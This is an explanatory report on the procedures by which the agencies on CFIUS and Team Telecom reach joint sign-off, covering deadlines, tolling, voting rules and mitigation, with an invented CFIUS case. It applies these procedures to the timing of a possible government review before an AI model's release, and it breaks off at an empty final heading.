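# How Joint Agency Sign-off Works in CFIUS and Team Telecom, and What It Would Do to the Timing of an AI Release Review

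## The two committees and the question they raise for AI

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) and Team Telecom are committees of US government agencies that look for security risks in foreign involvement in American business. CFIUS reviews foreign acquisitions of American companies and some smaller investments in them. Team Telecom reviews applications for telecommunications licences in which foreigners hold an interest, and advises the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which grants those licences. On both committees, departments with different duties have to settle on one answer before a legal deadline.

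Their experience bears on how long an AI release review would take if several security agencies had to agree before a developer could release a model, and on whether requiring their agreement would improve the review. The federal government came close to testing this in 2026. A draft presidential order called on developers to give the government access to certain advanced models up to 90 days before release, according to a Politico report cited by SiliconANGLE (2026). The order that President Trump signed on June 2, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, instead provides for voluntary access for up to 30 days before a model goes to other trusted partners.

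Neither committee has authority over the release of an AI model. CFIUS could well review a foreign purchase of an AI company, but it would examine the buyer and what the purchase gives the buyer access to. The lessons for AI are therefore mostly in the committees' procedures, which determine which agencies have a vote, which may only object, when the review period starts, and who decides if the agencies cannot.

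### What each committee reviews and who decides

The Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026) describes three types of transaction that CFIUS covers. The main one is a merger or acquisition that could put an American business under foreign control. The committee also reviews some non-controlling investments in businesses that deal in critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, and some land purchases, such as those near military bases. Most parties may choose whether to notify the committee. They have a reason to do so, because a cleared deal is largely safe from later action, while an unreported one stays open to review indefinitely. In 2024 the committee reviewed 325 filings.

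The Secretary of the Treasury chairs CFIUS. Its website lists nine standing members. Seven are departments: Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Justice, State and the Treasury. The other two are the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Office of the US Trade Representative. Congress named the seven departments in the governing statute, section 4565 of *Title 50* of the U.S. Code. President George W. Bush added the trade and science offices in *Executive Order 13456* (2008). The Director of National Intelligence and the Secretary of Labor are nonvoting members. The Secretary of Agriculture joins for cases about farmland or the food industry, and five White House offices observe.

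The committee can close a case, with or without conditions, and can suspend a pending deal while it works. Only the President can prohibit a deal, according to the Treasury Department's *CFIUS Reform* (2008), and CFIUS refers a case to the President when it wants a prohibition or cannot decide whether to recommend one. Presidents had prohibited 11 transactions by April 2026, by the Congressional Research Service's count, and two of those orders never took effect. That number understates the committee's power, because companies often abandon deals before the President acts. In 2024, parties abandoned seven deals after CFIUS could not resolve its concerns or after they refused its proposed conditions.

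Team Telecom is smaller. Under the White House's *Executive Order 13913* (2020), it has three voting members: the Attorney General, who chairs it, and the Secretaries of Defense and Homeland Security. The President may add others. A larger group of advisors, including the Secretaries of State, the Treasury and Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, may oppose some recommendations but cannot vote. According to the Justice Department's *The Committee for the Assessment of Foreign Participation in the United States*, the applications that reach the committee include requests to provide telephone or data service between the United States and other countries, to land an undersea cable on American territory, to transfer either kind of licence to a new owner, and to exceed the legal limits on foreign ownership of broadcasters and wireless carriers.

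Team Telecom can tell the FCC that it has no objection to an application, or advise the FCC to refuse it or attach conditions, but the FCC makes the decision as part of its own judgement of the public interest. In practice the FCC tends to wait for this advice, so Team Telecom can delay a transaction even though its role is only advisory. For example, T-Mobile plans to pay $2 billion for half of a joint venture that would combine two fibre companies, and the FCC will not rule on the deal until the committee finishes, according to Law360's *Team Telecom Probing T-Mobile's Plan To Buy Fiber Co. Stake*. One of the committee's newest cases began in December 2026, when officials took up a proposed partnership that would merge Verizon and BT's international networks for business customers (Keith, 2026, *Justice Department Begins National Security Review of Verizon-BT Applications*).

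The committees are easy to confuse because all three members of Team Telecom also sit on CFIUS, and one deal can need both reviews, which run independently. The Treasury chairs CFIUS, but its Secretary is an advisor to Team Telecom. The 120-day and 90-day periods that people sometimes attribute to CFIUS apply only to Team Telecom.

| | CFIUS | Team Telecom |
|---|---|---|
| Short-form filing | Assessment, 30 days | None |
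| First period | Review, up to 45 days | Initial review, up to 120 days |
| Second period, if needed | Investigation, up to 45 days | Secondary assessment, up to 90 days |
| Extension | One of 15 days, in extraordinary circumstances | At the committee's choice, if the applicant fails to answer further questions |
| What starts the first period | The chair accepts the written notice | The chair finds the applicant's answers complete |
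| Final decision | President, within 15 days | FCC, with no period in the order |

A coincidence may add to the confusion. The two CFIUS periods, the extension and the President's 15 days add up to 120 days, the same length as Team Telecom's first period. Team Telecom's two periods total 210 days, not counting any time for disagreement. Its first period is more than two and a half times as long as that of CFIUS, and its second is twice as long, though *Executive Order Formalizes "Team Telecom" to Review Foreign Participation in U.S. Telecommunications*, by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, called them "slightly longer."

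### How the committees came about

President Gerald Ford created CFIUS in 1975 with *Executive Order 11858*. Oil-exporting countries were rapidly buying American stocks and bonds, and some people suspected political motives. The committee was meant partly to calm Congress. Its purpose, according to a Treasury memorandum cited in the Congressional Research Service's 2020 history, *The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)*, was to "dissuade Congress from enacting new restrictions" on foreign investment. The committee met only ten times between 1975 and 1980.

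CFIUS became busier in the 1980s, mostly because the Department of Defense kept asking it to look at particular deals. In 1988 Congress passed the Exon-Florio provision, named after its sponsors, which gave the President the power to block foreign takeovers that threatened national security. President Reagan delegated the reviews to CFIUS, which had mainly gathered and analysed data but now advised on whether deals should go ahead.

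The 2007 and 2018 statutes each followed a political alarm. In 2006 CFIUS cleared Dubai Ports World, a company controlled by a foreign government, to take over commercial operations at six American ports. The committee cleared the deal in its initial review period, then 30 days, but many members of Congress believed the law required a further 45-day investigation. The company sold the port operations to an American owner. Congress responded with the Foreign Investment and National Security Act of 2007, which established CFIUS in statute, made intelligence analysis part of the process, and required senior officials to certify to Congress that no security concern remained in a case they had cleared.

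Congress passed the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act in 2018 because it was worried about Chinese investment in American technology. The law extended the committee's reach to investments that don't give the foreign investor control and to land near sensitive sites. It also lengthened the first period from 30 to 45 days and gave the intelligence agencies 30 days for their analysis, up from 20. These laws made the review more thorough on paper by requiring more signatures and allowing more time.

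For more than 20 years, Team Telecom was an informal working group with no fixed deadline. The Justice Department, including the FBI, and the Department of Defense made up the original group, and Homeland Security joined later. Officials "informally" called the three departments Team Telecom, according to a public notice from the FCC (2020). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes years of complaints from applicants about long delays and a lack of structure and transparency. It gives the example of China Mobile USA. The security agencies' advice reached the FCC six years after the company applied, and the FCC refused the application in 2019, largely on the basis of that advice.

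China Mobile's application was a single, atypical case, so it does not establish how long the informal group usually took. Still, the FCC saw enough of a problem to start work in June 2016 on rules for a faster process. It had not finished them when President Trump signed Executive Order 13913 on April 4, 2020. That order turned the working group into a formal committee with a chair, a voting rule and the periods in the table. The nickname "Team Telecom" can mean either the informal group before April 2020 or the formal committee since.

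### What each kind of agency brings

CFIUS breaks the risk of a transaction into three parts. The threat is what the foreign party intends and is able to do. The vulnerability is whatever in the American business the party could exploit. The consequence is the harm to national security if it did. Few agencies know all three well, which is the best argument for having several of them review a transaction together.

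The Director of National Intelligence writes the threat assessments for both committees, normally within 30 days, drawing on the views of the other intelligence agencies. Congress gave the Director no vote on CFIUS and no policy role there beyond providing analysis, and it requires the committee to protect the independence of that analysis. This is presumably to keep the assessment of the facts separate from the negotiation over what to do. The separation is less strict on Team Telecom, where the Director is also one of the advisors who may oppose a recommendation.

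The Department of Defense knows what the armed forces buy and where they operate, so it can often see a vulnerability that the companies would miss. In 1983 a Japanese firm tried to buy an American maker of specialty steel. The Department classified the metals because they were used in military aircraft, and the firm withdrew its offer. In 2012 President Obama stopped a company with Chinese owners from acquiring a wind farm business because it was near a military facility. Homeland Security has a related interest in civilian infrastructure.

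Law enforcement agencies matter more on Team Telecom than on CFIUS, because Team Telecom's mandate covers risks to "national security or law enforcement interests", while CFIUS considers only national security. Telephone and data networks support the emergency services and carry a great deal of sensitive information, and their operators could misuse them. The Justice Department has an additional role in CFIUS cases, because the President can direct the Attorney General to go to court to make an unwilling buyer sell.

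The economic agencies, chiefly the Treasury, Commerce and the Trade Representative, are better placed to judge the harm a refusal would do. The White House's 2008 order declares a policy, which they work under, of supporting foreign investment "unequivocally" as far as security allows. They hold the chair and three of the nine votes on CFIUS. They have no votes on Team Telecom, although as advisors they may submit an assessment of opposing risks, such as those of turning an investor away. One would expect this to make Team Telecom readier to refuse an application or attach conditions, though the rules alone cannot show whether it does. Anyone designing an AI review should still treat the choice of voting agencies as at least as important as their number, since a panel made up only of security agencies has no member responsible for weighing the harm of delay.

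### How agencies agree, and what stops the clock

Both committees aim for consensus, meaning a decision that no participating agency still objects to. This is a weaker condition than a unanimous vote. Suppose Defense wants to refuse an application, Justice would grant it with conditions, and Homeland Security has no strong view. If Justice persuades Defense to drop its objection, the committee has a consensus without Homeland Security declaring its support, which a unanimous vote would require. Under a majority vote, Justice and Homeland Security could adopt the conditions over Defense's objection.

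The difference between requiring consensus and allowing a majority vote affects timing. If a committee requires consensus, one determined agency can prolong a case, and the others can either keep talking or pass the decision upwards. A majority vote gives them a way to finish. In Team Telecom, officials first try for consensus. If they fail, the three members vote, and the chair settles a tie. A tie can arise only if a member abstains or is absent, or if the President has added a member. CFIUS sends cases it cannot decide to the President.

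An agency's sign-off is its recorded agreement that the committee may close a case or send a recommendation. Before that point, a lead agency, which is in charge of all or part of a case, does much of the work. In CFIUS, the Treasury Secretary chooses the lead agency, and the Treasury and a co-lead agency usually conduct the review together. In Team Telecom, the chair designates the lead agency, which the order calls a Lead Member. The lead agency typically handles the questions to the companies and negotiates with them on the committee's behalf, so the companies don't have to deal with every department separately.

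The government negotiates mitigation, which means conditions that reduce a security risk enough for the deal or the licence to go ahead. When the French company Alcatel bought the American company Lucent in 2006, for example, the government approved the purchase only after the companies accepted limits on Alcatel's access to sensitive work at Bell Labs, Lucent's research arm. Team Telecom distinguishes standard measures, which its members and advisors have agreed on in advance, from measures that officials devise for a particular case. If standard measures are enough, the case can end in the initial review. Otherwise, the committee moves on to the secondary assessment, which allows another 90 days.

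Tolling means stopping a legal clock, so that the days do not count towards a deadline. Congress has provided that every CFIUS deadline tolls while the government is without funding, so a shutdown can lawfully delay a case for weeks. Team Telecom's 120-day clock starts only with the completeness determination, the chair's finding that the applicant has answered all the committee's questions. The order does not limit how long the questioning may last, so a company can face a long delay before the clock starts. Davis Wright Tremaine raised this doubt within weeks of the order, and warned that it was unclear how much discipline the new deadlines would impose. The same doubt would apply to a 30-day or 90-day limit on an AI review if the reviewing agencies could decide for themselves when a developer had told them enough.

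## How a CFIUS case gets agency agreement

CFIUS also spends time on a case before its clock starts, though Congress has limited part of that time. Its procedure comes from three sets of rules. Congress wrote the governing statute, section 721 of the Defense Production Act. Executive Order 11858, as President Bush amended it in 2008, governs how the agencies work together. The Treasury's regulations, in part 800 of title 31, fill in the details. A single agency's power to prolong a case rests mainly on the order and the regulations. A President can change the order, and the Treasury can change its regulations, without asking Congress.

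### Before the clock starts

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Procedures for notices*, companies should send any draft notice at least five business days before the formal one. A notice names the buyer's owners up to the ultimate parent, lists the American firm's classified contracts from the past five years, and sets out the buyer's plans for factories and research. According to CFIUS, notices are often incomplete because the companies describe their products or the deal unclearly, leave out a site's location, or fail to certify the document properly.

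The Staff Chairperson, who heads the Treasury's Office of Investment Reviews and Investigations, decides whether a notice is complete. If the companies formally concede that the deal falls within the committee's jurisdiction, the committee has 10 business days to comment on a draft, and another 10 to comment on the formal notice or accept it. Even a company that answers every comment on the same day could therefore wait four weeks before its review begins. Without that concession, the committee has no deadline for responding. The rules also don't limit the number of rounds of comments.

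The Staff Chairperson sends draft notices to all the members, so any agency can point out gaps, but only Treasury has to find the notice complete. Treasury must also confirm that the companies have paid the fee. The Staff Chairperson then accepts the notice on the next business day, which is day 1 of the review.

### The 45-day review

At the start of the review, the Treasury tells the companies which agency, if any, will lead the case with it. Under the White House order, the lead agency must tell the chair about any material step early enough for the committee to change or stop it. Other members may make their own inquiries, but they can speak to the companies only through the lead agency or in its presence. The law firm Latham & Watkins reports in its *CFIUS Booklet Key Questions Answered 2025* (2025) that Treasury staff handle almost all communication with the companies.

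The companies have three business days to answer each question, unless the Staff Chairperson gives them more time. If they miss the deadline, the Staff Chairperson may reject the notice, in which case they have to file again. CFIUS often asks about matters the notice left out, such as the firm's cyber products, its place in supply chains, or its research in areas like artificial intelligence.

The Director of National Intelligence must deliver the threat assessment by day 30 and identify any gaps in the intelligence behind it. That can leave the agencies only 15 days to study it, agree on a response and negotiate any conditions. The Director may start work before the Treasury accepts the notice, which is one reason to send a draft notice first. If the Director has analysed the same buyer within the past 12 months, basic threat information can replace the full assessment.

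Each department also has to settle its own position. At the U.S. Department of Defense, one office consults others across the department, works out the department's view of the risk and recommends an outcome to CFIUS. The rules set no separate deadline for this internal work, so it takes time from the same 45 days.

If the agencies are satisfied, the committee can close the case during the review. The chair and the head of the lead agency must then certify to Congress that the relevant security factors were fully considered and that the committee has determined that no security concern remains unresolved. Each may delegate the signature, but not below the rank of Assistant Secretary of the Treasury or its equivalent at the lead agency. The same minimum rank now applies after an investigation, but in the 2018 edition of the U.S. Code, only a Deputy Secretary or an equivalent official could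 sign for a department head at that stage.

Most member agencies therefore sign nothing that goes to Congress. The certificate records the committee's view, but only the Treasury and the lead agency sign it. The required ranks are also a little odd, because an Assistant Secretary can certify that a deal is safe, but only an Under Secretary or higher can start a review of a deal that the companies did not report.

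### What one dissatisfied agency can do

A single member can prevent the committee from closing a case at the end of the review. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Determination of whether to undertake an investigation*, as it stood in February 2026, requires an investigation if a member tells the Staff Chairperson that it believes the deal threatens national security and that the threat has not been mitigated. The member doesn't have to prove the threat at this point, and no rule allows the Treasury to overrule the member. The committee's two nonvoting members do not have this power.

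President Bush added this one-member rule in his 2008 order, and the Treasury Department said at the time that it would help all members participate fully. Under the statute, an investigation follows if the committee finds an unresolved threat, or if the lead agency recommends an investigation and the committee agrees. Because Congress did not create the one-member rule, a later President could remove it.

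To meet the test, an agency has to believe there is an unmitigated threat, so wanting more time is not strictly enough. The committee seems to take a looser view in practice. CFIUS explains in its annual report for 2025 that it may open an investigation if it needs more time to complete its assessment.

A deal that would give a foreign government control of an American business goes to investigation even if nobody objects. So does a deal that would give any foreign buyer control of critical infrastructure, if the committee thinks this could harm national security and no one has dealt with the risk. The Treasury and the lead agency can avoid the investigation by jointly determining that the deal will not harm national security. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of the Treasury, and the head or deputy head of the lead agency, can make that determination. Another member could still force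 an investigation by stating that it believes the deal poses a threat.

### The investigation and the President's decision

The investigation starts no later than the end of the review, and the agencies keep working from the same notice. The committee should close the case or send it to the President within 45 days of starting the investigation.

A member can hold up a case at the end of the review on a stated belief, but it must do more during the investigation. If it concludes that a deal poses an unresolved security concern, it must recommend that the committee suspend the deal, refer it to the President or seek conditions. It must also propose or contribute to a risk-based analysis, which is the committee's written reasoning on the risk. If the members cannot reach consensus on that recommendation, those who prefer an alternative must justify it in writing.

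The single 15-day extension requires a signed request to the chair that describes the extraordinary circumstances in detail. Only the head or deputy head of a lead agency can make the request, and only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of the Treasury can grant it. The regulations define extraordinary circumstances as a force majeure event (such as a natural disaster) or a need to protect national security, and the chair decides whether a case qualifies. An agency that objects to a deal but is not leading the case cannot request the extension itself.

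The committee must refer a case to the President if it recommends suspending or prohibiting the deal, or if it cannot decide whether to recommend that. It may also refer a case to ask the President to decide. If the members cannot agree on a recommendation, the chair's report must set out their differing views, as it did for Nippon Steel's bid for U.S. Steel in 2024. The President then has 15 days to announce a decision.

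To suspend or prohibit a deal, the President must find credible evidence that the foreign buyer might take action that threatens national security. The President must also judge that other laws, apart from separate emergency economic powers, do not give adequate authority to deal with the threat. Courts cannot review these findings. An agency that wants the President to block a deal therefore needs more than general unease about foreign ownership. It has to argue that this particular buyer might threaten national security and that other laws are inadequate.

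### The short declaration

Companies can instead file a declaration, a short form that should generally be no more than five pages. Some deals require a declaration, including certain purchases of substantial interests by foreign governments and certain deals involving critical technologies. Even then, the companies may file a full notice instead. Within 30 days of receiving a declaration, the committee can clear the deal, ask for a full notice, start a review on its own initiative, or tell the companies that it cannot finish its work based on the declaration.

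Clearing a declaration requires the same certificate to Congress as closing a review, signed by officials of the same minimum rank. The rules contain no separate one-member rule for declarations, perhaps because the agencies hardly need one. If they disagree on day 30, the committee can tell the companies that it is unable to conclude. The companies then have no protection against a later review, but they may file a full notice, which starts a new 45-day period. A declaration on which the agencies don't agree can therefore add 30 days to a case that would have needed a full notice anyway.

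### Where the law requires agreement

The three sets of rules neither require CFIUS to decide by consensus nor set up a vote. Congress used the word "consensus" in the paragraph on what members must do if they fail to reach it, which suggests that legislators expected the committee to seek agreement. Latham & Watkins calls CFIUS "consensus-driven", which fairly describes its practice, but the legal requirements are narrower.

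Under the 2008 order, the chair may generally act for the committee after consulting the members, without needing their agreement. The order, the statute and the regulations make exceptions for the most important decisions.

| Decision | Who must act | Lowest rank that can act | Effect of one member's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept a notice | Staff Chairperson | Staff Chairperson | No power to block |
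| Close a case after the review | Committee decides; Treasury and lead agency certify | Assistant Secretary, for the certificate | Forces an investigation, if the member believes in an unmitigated threat |
| Propose conditions | Committee approves | Not stated | Not stated; consensus in practice |
| Extend the investigation | Lead agency requests; Treasury grants | Deputy Secretary or deputy head | No power to block, unless the member leads the case |
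| Close a case after the investigation | Committee decides; Treasury and lead agency certify | Assistant Secretary, for the certificate | Written alternative; referral if the committee cannot decide whether to recommend a block |
| Prohibit a deal | President | President | Not applicable |

The rules come closest to requiring consensus at the end of the review. The committee cannot close a case at that point if any voting member believes that an unmitigated threat remains. No equivalent rule applies at the end of the investigation. The regulations require a referral if the committee is "unable to reach a decision", but they do not define that phrase. If eight members wanted to clear a deal and one wanted to block it, the chair could argue that the committee had reached a decision.

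Such an argument would break with the committee's practice. The Treasury and the lead agency would also have to certify to Congress that no concern remained unresolved, even though the dissenting member had put its reasons in writing. The congressional leaders and committee members who receive these certificates can ask for a briefing on any closed case, and few senior officials would want to explain there why they had overruled the Department of Defense on a question of national security. If the dissenting agency is also leading the case, its own head or a senior delegate has to sign the certificate, so the Treasury cannot complete it alone.

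The referral rule covers disagreements about whether the President should suspend or prohibit a deal, but it doesn't directly address disagreements about conditions when every agency would let the deal proceed. In that case, the committee could still ask the President to decide, or the stricter agency could argue that the deal should not go ahead on weaker terms.

### How agencies clear conditions

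An agency that wants to impose conditions on a deal must first persuade the committee. It writes a statement that identifies the risk, taking account of the Director of National Intelligence's threat assessment, and sets out the measures it considers reasonably necessary. If the committee agrees that conditions are appropriate and approves the measures, the lead agency negotiates them with the companies. The committee can seek conditions only for a risk that other laws do not adequately address. It must also determine that the conditions would resolve the security concern, considering whether they would work in practice and whether officials could verify compliance.

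All of this happens during the review or the investigation, because Congress has allowed no separate period for negotiation. If the companies ask for a material change, the lead agency has to go back to the chair, who consults the other members again, so approving the change could take much longer than drafting it.

The Treasury proposed giving companies three business days to respond each time the committee offered terms. Several commenters objected that this was too short, because the committee might propose terms without fully understanding the business, and companies would need to consult their own staff. Under the final rule (Federal Register, 2024), the Staff Chairperson may set a deadline of at least three business days when circumstances call for one, and may reject the notice of a company that misses it.

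One commenter suggested that the committee should also have a deadline for proposing terms. The Treasury replied that this was "not feasible", because the committee must coordinate experts and staff across nine member agencies. The committee therefore has only the overall limit on the case, while the companies can face a deadline for each response. The reply is good evidence that the Treasury regards agreement among agencies as a constraint on timing, though it does not show how many days coordination usually takes.

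While a case is open, the committee can suspend the deal or impose temporary or final conditions to protect national security. It doesn't need the companies' consent, but a risk-based analysis must support the action. A cautious agency can propose these measures instead of asking for more time, but it has to persuade the rest of the committee to use them.

### If the period ends without a decision

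Congress requires the committee to finish on time but sets no automatic result for a missed deadline. A deal is neither approved nor prohibited just because 45 or 90 days have passed. Its protection from later review depends on a written notice that the committee has completed all action, or on an announcement that the President will not act. The committee can suspend a deal only during the review or investigation, so an undecided committee has a strong reason to refer the case to the President before time runs out.

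The companies can also ask to withdraw their notice, and the committee ordinarily agrees. Only the companies can ask to withdraw a notice they filed, but an agency that keeps objecting can leave them little choice if they expect the President to side with it. The committee may set a date for them to file again and impose protections in the meantime. The regulations treat the second filing as a new notice, so another 45-day review begins, and another investigation may follow. A case can therefore last longer than the legal limits on one review and investigation.

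### An invented case

Suppose a privately owned Norwegian company agrees to buy a firm in Ohio that makes infrared sensors, some of them for the US Navy. The companies concede that CFIUS has jurisdiction. The committee comments on their draft notice, and they correct it and file a formal notice.

On day 1, the Staff Chairperson accepts the notice, and Treasury names the Defense Department as co-lead. On day 9, Defense asks whether the Navy's sensors share any designs with the commercial ones. The companies reply within three business days. By day 20, the other members have seen the answers and have no further questions.

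The threat assessment arrives on day 30. Intelligence analysts see no hostile intent in the buyer, but the buyer runs a laboratory with a company that supplies a rival country's armed forces, and the analysts know little about who works there. Treasury officials think existing export controls would keep the Navy's designs out of the laboratory, and they are ready to clear the deal. Defense officials are not, because export controls would not stop the buyer from closing the Ohio factory, the Navy's only supplier.

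Between days 31 and 44, Defense writes its risk analysis and proposes two conditions. The buyer would have to keep production in Ohio for five years, and only government-vetted staff could see the Navy's designs. The Commerce Department objects that the second condition duplicates export controls. Defense cannot propose the conditions to the companies until the committee approves them.

On day 45, a Defense official tells the Staff Chairperson that the department believes the deal poses an unmitigated threat. The committee then has to open an investigation, which begins the next day, even if all the other members would clear the deal. On day 53, Defense drops the condition about vetting, and the committee approves the remaining condition.

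The lead agency sends the companies the proposed terms on day 54. A week later, the companies offer to keep production in Ohio for three years instead of five. Defense would accept this if the companies also kept a reserve of spare sensors, so the chair consults the members again. The companies sign the revised agreement on day 78. On day 82, Assistant Secretaries at the Treasury and Defense sign the certificate, and the Treasury tells the companies the case is over. Defense's objection has added 52 days, and the Navy has a more secure supply of sensors.

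Suppose the companies refuse to make any promise about production, and on day 90 Defense still wants to block the deal. The Secretary of Defense could have asked for the 15-day extension before then, but would have had to explain why the circumstances were extraordinary. The companies could withdraw and file again, which would return them to day 1. If they don't, and the committee cannot decide whether to recommend a prohibition, the chair must send both departments' arguments to the President, who has until day 105 to announce a decision.

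The case could have ended differently if Treasury had chosen the Energy Department as lead agency instead of Defense. Defense could still have forced the investigation on day 45, but its signature would not have been needed on day 90. To get the case to the President, it would have had to rely on the committee's habit of seeking consensus.

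## How a Team Telecom case gets agency agreement

Team Telecom relies less on consensus than CFIUS does, because Executive Order 13913 lets its members settle disagreements by vote. Its members also have more time to review a case. But the order largely lets the committee's chair, the Attorney General, decide when the review period starts, and that can affect the length of a case more than the voting rule does.

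Team Telecom, unlike CFIUS, has no statute of its own. It relies instead on the FCC's licensing powers and long practice of deferring to the security agencies, as the telecommunications lawyer Kent Bressie pointed out in *President Trump Formalizes Team Telecom Process for Reviewing Foreign Investments* (2020). A case therefore follows both the President's order and the FCC's regulations.

### How a case reaches the committee

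The order does not specify which applications the FCC must refer. Bressie explains that it could not, because the FCC is an independent agency that answers to Congress. Under its own rules, the FCC generally refers an application if a foreign investor owns at least 10% of the applicant, directly or indirectly. It may also refer other applications. According to the law firm Milbank (2020), the FCC's 2020 rules excluded applications to provide international service from referral if Team Telecom had cleared the company without conditions in the past 18 months and the company had no new foreign owners to report.

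Several companies wanted the FCC to speed up cases from allied countries. The FCC refused because an applicant from an allied country could still be a security risk. It still expected the agencies to clear low-risk applications within 120 days.

The FCC refers a case by listing the application in a public notice. If the agencies want to review it, they must ask the FCC, on the public record and before the comment period ends, to defer its decision. If they don't ask, the FCC may decide without them.

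### Why the completeness determination matters so much

The agencies used to send an applicant their first questions only after the FCC had referred the case. They asked about the company's officers and directors, its business plans, its network, and anyone who owned 5% or more of it. The FCC (2021) replaced this practice with standard questions, which applicants answer before they file with the FCC or at the same time. The answers go directly to the committee, so it can start reading before the referral.

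Under the FCC's *Standard Questions for Submarine Cable Landing License Application*, the committee can follow up with questions tailored to the applicant. The FCC gives the committee 30 days from the referral to send them. If the committee misses that deadline, the FCC can allow more time or start the 120-day clock itself. If the committee has no tailored questions, the 120 days begin when it tells the FCC so.

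If the committee sends its questions on time, however, the clock starts only when the chair determines that the answers are complete. The order sets no test for completeness and no limit on questioning, and the FCC chose not to add a limit. It wrote in the Federal Register that "we are not limiting by rule the time the Chair has" to certify the answers.

Suppose the applicant and the committee exchange questions and answers for 150 days, and the committee then takes its full 120 days for the initial review. The review ends 270 days after the first question. If the President halved the 120-day period, the applicant would save at most 60 days, and a few more rounds of questions could use up that saving, while a limit on questioning could save much more.

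The chair also has a reason to delay the determination, which starts the 120-day clock. Officials can ask more questions afterwards, but the clock keeps running while the applicant answers. The agencies can analyse a case before the determination, so the order would let a chair who expected a difficult case wait until the agencies were nearly ready and still meet the deadline.

The chair faces some checks. The order requires the chair to keep the other members informed and to consult them before taking any material action, though they have no vote on completeness. The FCC also requires the committee to report when it sends tailored questions and when the chair accepts the answers, so anyone can see how long that stage took. This may discourage the worst delays.

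A slow start in Team Telecom can also hold up a CFIUS case. Bressie reported in 2020 that the Justice Department, which sits on both committees, refused to clear a deal in CFIUS until Team Telecom had finished any related review. So a company could answer all of CFIUS's questions on time and still have to wait for Team Telecom's completeness determination.

### The 120-day initial review

The threat assessment is due within 30 days of the completeness determination, or of the chair's request if that comes sooner. The chair can therefore request the assessment while the applicant is still answering questions. Even if the chair waits, the agencies have 90 days left after the assessment arrives, compared with as few as 15 in a CFIUS review.

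By day 120, the committee must reach one of three findings:

- The licence raises no current risk to national security or law enforcement.
- Standard mitigation measures would deal with any risk.
- Standard measures would not be enough, so the case needs a secondary assessment.

The committee cannot recommend a refusal at this stage. Even if all three members want one on day 20, they must first open a secondary assessment, though they could complete it quickly.

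Any CFIUS member can force an investigation, but the order gives no single member of Team Telecom that power. It also doesn't specify how the members decide whether to open a secondary assessment. The voting rule covers recommendations, and a separate rule provides for a majority vote on whether to review an existing licence. The members would presumably seek consensus on opening a secondary assessment too, and vote if they couldn't reach it.

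Under the order, a secondary assessment depends on the risk, not on the agencies' workload. The FCC's *Time frames for executive branch review of applications, petitions, and/or other filings* (2021) is looser, allowing the agencies to report that they need "additional time" as long as they explain publicly why they could not finish. CFIUS treats its investigations in much the same way.

### How standard mitigation shortens a case

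The order gave the members 90 days to define the standard measures in a memorandum with the Director of National Intelligence. The advisors have already accepted these measures, so the chair does not have to consult them again each time the committee recommends one.

The committee sends its recommendation to the FCC through the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, which has seven days to pass it on. A case that ends with standard measures should therefore reach the FCC by day 127. If the committee wants a refusal or non-standard measures, and nobody objects, the FCC (2020) puts the limit at day 238. The 111-day difference gives an applicant a strong incentive to accept standard terms, even if it thinks some are unnecessary.

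The conditions take the form of either a letter of assurances, which only the applicant signs, or a national security agreement, which is a contract that the agencies sign too. The FCC then usually makes compliance a condition of the licence, so a company that breaks its promises can lose the licence.

The FCC has also made some routine promises unnecessary. The agencies often asked companies to confirm that they would obey the law requiring carriers to build networks that permit lawful wiretaps, and to name a US citizen or permanent resident as a contact for legal requests. Under the 2020 rules, telecommunications companies certify both points when they apply. Some companies objected that they already had to obey the wiretap law. The FCC replied that certifying would be a small burden and would leave the committee with less to negotiate.

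The committee does not have to use a standard measure. As Bressie noted, it can still ask for something else, and then the case takes the longer route.

### The secondary assessment and an applicant's silence

The 90-day secondary assessment starts when the committee decides to open it. If the committee opens it on day 50 because the members see that standard measures won't work, they have until day 140, not day 210. During this period, an agency that wants a refusal or conditions must support its proposal with a written risk-based analysis. If the committee finds credible evidence that the licence poses a risk, it must recommend refusal or conditions.

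If an applicant stays silent before the completeness determination, the clock does not start. If it fails to respond to a further request after that, the committee may extend the current period or recommend that the FCC dismiss the application without prejudice, which leaves the company free to apply again. The order does not limit the length of an extension. It also gives the applicant no fixed number of days to answer, whereas companies in CFIUS have three business days.

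The order lets the committee extend a period if the applicant "fails to respond". Bressie reads this as covering incomplete answers as well as missing ones, which would let the committee extend both periods by judging an answer inadequate. An applicant that had sent a partial answer could dispute the extension on the grounds that it did respond, but it would be arguing with the agencies whose approval it needs.

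The committee cannot extend a period just because the company changes its application. Under the FCC's rules, even a major amendment, such as a new owner, does not restart the 120 days. The committee has to consider the change in the time left, unless it extends the period while it gets more information from the company. If the change comes late, the committee can also ask the FCC for a longer extension.

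### From consensus to a vote

Each member can appoint a senior executive to act for them, and these executives first try to reach consensus. If they fail, the Attorney General and the two Secretaries decide the matter themselves by majority vote. According to Bressie, a disagreement at this point could stall a case for years before 2020.

Suppose Defense and Homeland Security want the FCC to refuse a licence for an undersea cable. The Justice Department would allow the licence on the condition that only government-vetted staff can enter the landing station, which is not a condition on the standard list. The senior officials cannot agree, so the three members vote, two to one for refusal. The Attorney General loses despite being chair, because the chair's preference carries extra weight only in a tie.

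The advisors can now object, because the committee wants to recommend refusal. The chair must notify them and share the analysis as far as the law allows, and they have 21 days to say whether they object. Suppose the Secretary of Commerce objects and submits an assessment of the harm to American companies that need the cable's capacity. The senior officials for the members and advisors must then "promptly" confer. If they reach consensus, the recommendation goes to the FCC. Otherwise, the chair brings in the members and advisors themselves, who have 30 days from the original notification to resolve the objection.

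If they fail to agree, the three members vote again without the advisors. Commerce has had its argument heard a second time, but it can change the result only by persuading a member to switch votes. If it persuades Homeland Security to accept the vetting condition, a new majority supports a conditional licence.

The chair must tell the President within seven days of a contested vote if either side wanted a refusal or non-standard measures. The FCC cannot receive the recommendation until at least 15 days after the President is told. The order does not require the President to act during those 15 days, but Bressie infers that the President could use them to direct the agencies to take a different position.

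The President may hear about some cases that the advisors do not. If Defense wants to refuse a licence, but Justice and Homeland Security outvote it and recommend granting the licence with standard measures, the chair must notify the President because Defense wanted a refusal. The chair does not have to notify the advisors, because the committee is not recommending a refusal.

### Counting the days

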